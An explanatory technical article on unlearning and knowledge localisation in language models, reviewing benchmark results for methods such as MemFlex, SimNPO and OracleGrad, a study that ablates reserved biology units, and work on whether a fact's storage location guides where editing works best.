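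The location score is the probability that a method changed a randomly chosen weight assigned to the forgotten people more than a randomly chosen other weight. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers tried several measures of change and used the best score for each method.

The table shows results for driver's licence numbers in the 1-billion-weight model. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

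| Method | Details to forget | Details to retain | Change in MMLU, points | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 64.9 | 81.7 | −0.4 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 0.0 | 96.9 | −1.1 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 0.9 | 100.0 | −2.9 | 0.516 |
| OracleGrad | 0.1 | 100.0 | −1.1 | 0.914 |

The outputs of MemFlex and SimNPO look about as good as those of OracleGrad, which was given the right location. The target answers are gone, the near control is almost intact and MMLU scores have barely changed. Yet neither method changed the assigned weights noticeably more than the other weights. Across all four kinds of personal detail and both model sizes, the three existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516 on location, while OracleGrad scored between 0.910 and 0.915.

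Some of the controls also missed damage to the model. After MemFlex, the model gave the full retained answers an average probability of 22.5 per cent, compared with 99.8 after OracleGrad. The correct tokens still ranked first, so accuracy did not reflect most of this damage. In the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO left the score on the retained details at 100 per cent but lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points. Its training included those details, so it preserved performance on this near control while badly damaging the rest of the model.

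The retained and forgotten details were also of different kinds, such as email addresses in one set and licence numbers in the other. The researchers chose this design because some methods performed poorly when both sets contained the same kind of detail. A control using the same kind of detail as the forgotten set would probably have shown more damage.

The low location scores don't show that the personal details remain. A score of 0.5 means that a method changed the assigned weights about as much as the other weights, not that it left them unchanged. A change elsewhere can also stop the model from giving an answer, because the model uses all its weights to answer a question.

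The scattered weights also make this score unsuitable for judging ordinary ablations. The three groups to forget cover 15 per cent of the eligible weights, so they include about 15 per cent of the weights in any neuron, or 300 in a neuron with 2,000. Zeroing whole neurons would therefore score close to 0.5 even if it removed the right facts and nothing else. To test neuron ablation fairly, the researchers would have to assign whole neurons to each group. In preliminary runs, they found that models could memorise the details about as well with whole neurons assigned.

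### Removing biology from a model built for it

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did assign whole units, so that an ordinary ablation could remove the knowledge afterwards. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The procedure had four parts:

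1. Biology articles, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text, changed only the reserved units.
2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved units off, so that the model learned to work without them.
3. The rest of the articles could change all the weights.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved units to zero.

They measured the loss on new articles (higher is worse). The near controls were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, and the far controls were culture, geography, and history and society. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model, a model that saw no biology articles, and one that saw neither biology nor the three nearby subjects.

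After the ablation, the model's loss on biology was higher than that of any comparison model. Its loss on the far controls was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, by about as much as if the ordinary model had been trained with 5 per cent less compute. Its loss on the near controls fell between those of the two models trained without some of the articles.

The model trained without biology articles also did worse on the near-control subjects than the ordinary model, so some of the ablated model's loss on them comes from not knowing biology and isn't a side effect of the ablation. If the intact model were the only comparison, the near controls would look like a partial failure. The fairest comparison for a near control is a model that never learned the target knowledge. Training such a model is practical at this size but extremely expensive at large sizes, and researchers who ablate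 an existing model rarely have one.

Shilov and colleagues also took a precaution relevant to the objection about patterns of expression. An ablation can raise the loss simply by making biological words very unlikely everywhere. So before measuring the loss, the researchers trained a correction that adds a fixed amount to each token's score, which can make a suppressed word common again without teaching the model when to use it. The loss on biology remained high after this correction, and the increase was spread across many tokens.

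In a smaller experiment, researchers estimated how much knowledge had ended up outside the reserved units. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and reserved some units for Spanish, but deliberately left 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. Training on this unlabelled text, about 144 million tokens, could change any weight. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of what the unlabelled text could have taught remained in the other weights.

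Researchers can estimate how much knowledge is left after ablation by finding how much training an ordinary model would need to do as well as the ablated one. But these models were small, and the tests measured how well they predict text, so the results don't show that every fact about biology had gone. The ablation also worked because training had steered the knowledge into known units, which training normally doesn't do.

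### Does location tell researchers where to intervene?

The layer with the strongest causal effect is a poor guide to where editing works best, even though it seems natural to delete or update a fact where it is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed this with causal tracing, which restores activations in a disrupted model to see which layers bring an answer back. The choice of layer to edit predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

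But the tracing might have been wrong about where the facts were. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, using synthetic facts whose location they knew. They put each fact either into Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They developed a localisation score without looking at the unlearning results, and it identified the location very accurately, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale that LACUNA uses.

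They then tried to unlearn 36 targets in each of the two places, using the same training steps and about 6 million adjustable weights. Intervening in the place that held the fact worked better for only 17 of the 36, about what chance would produce. At first sight, knowing where a fact is stored did not help in choosing where to intervene.

The other results suggest a simpler explanation for the agreement being close to half, which is that unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 targets. If half of the facts were in the adapter, always choosing LoRA would match the storage location in 18 cases, and a single exception would change that to 17 or 19. The study is good evidence that an accurate location need not identify the best intervention. It is much weaker evidence about how useful location would be for choosing between two interventions that work equally well on average.

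In LACUNA, knowing the location seemed to help. OracleGrad used very simple training and still removed the target details while preserving the others. But it differed from the other methods in both where and how it trained the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the location.

The best place to intervene also depends on how researchers plan to change the weights. Qian and colleagues scored groups of weights by the predicted effect of an unlearning method, counting both the forgetting and the damage to other answers. They did this separately for NPO and for SimNPO, which was developed from NPO. The two sets were the same size but shared only about a quarter of their members. A fact's location can't depend on which method someone later uses to remove it, so at most one of these sets could closely match that location.
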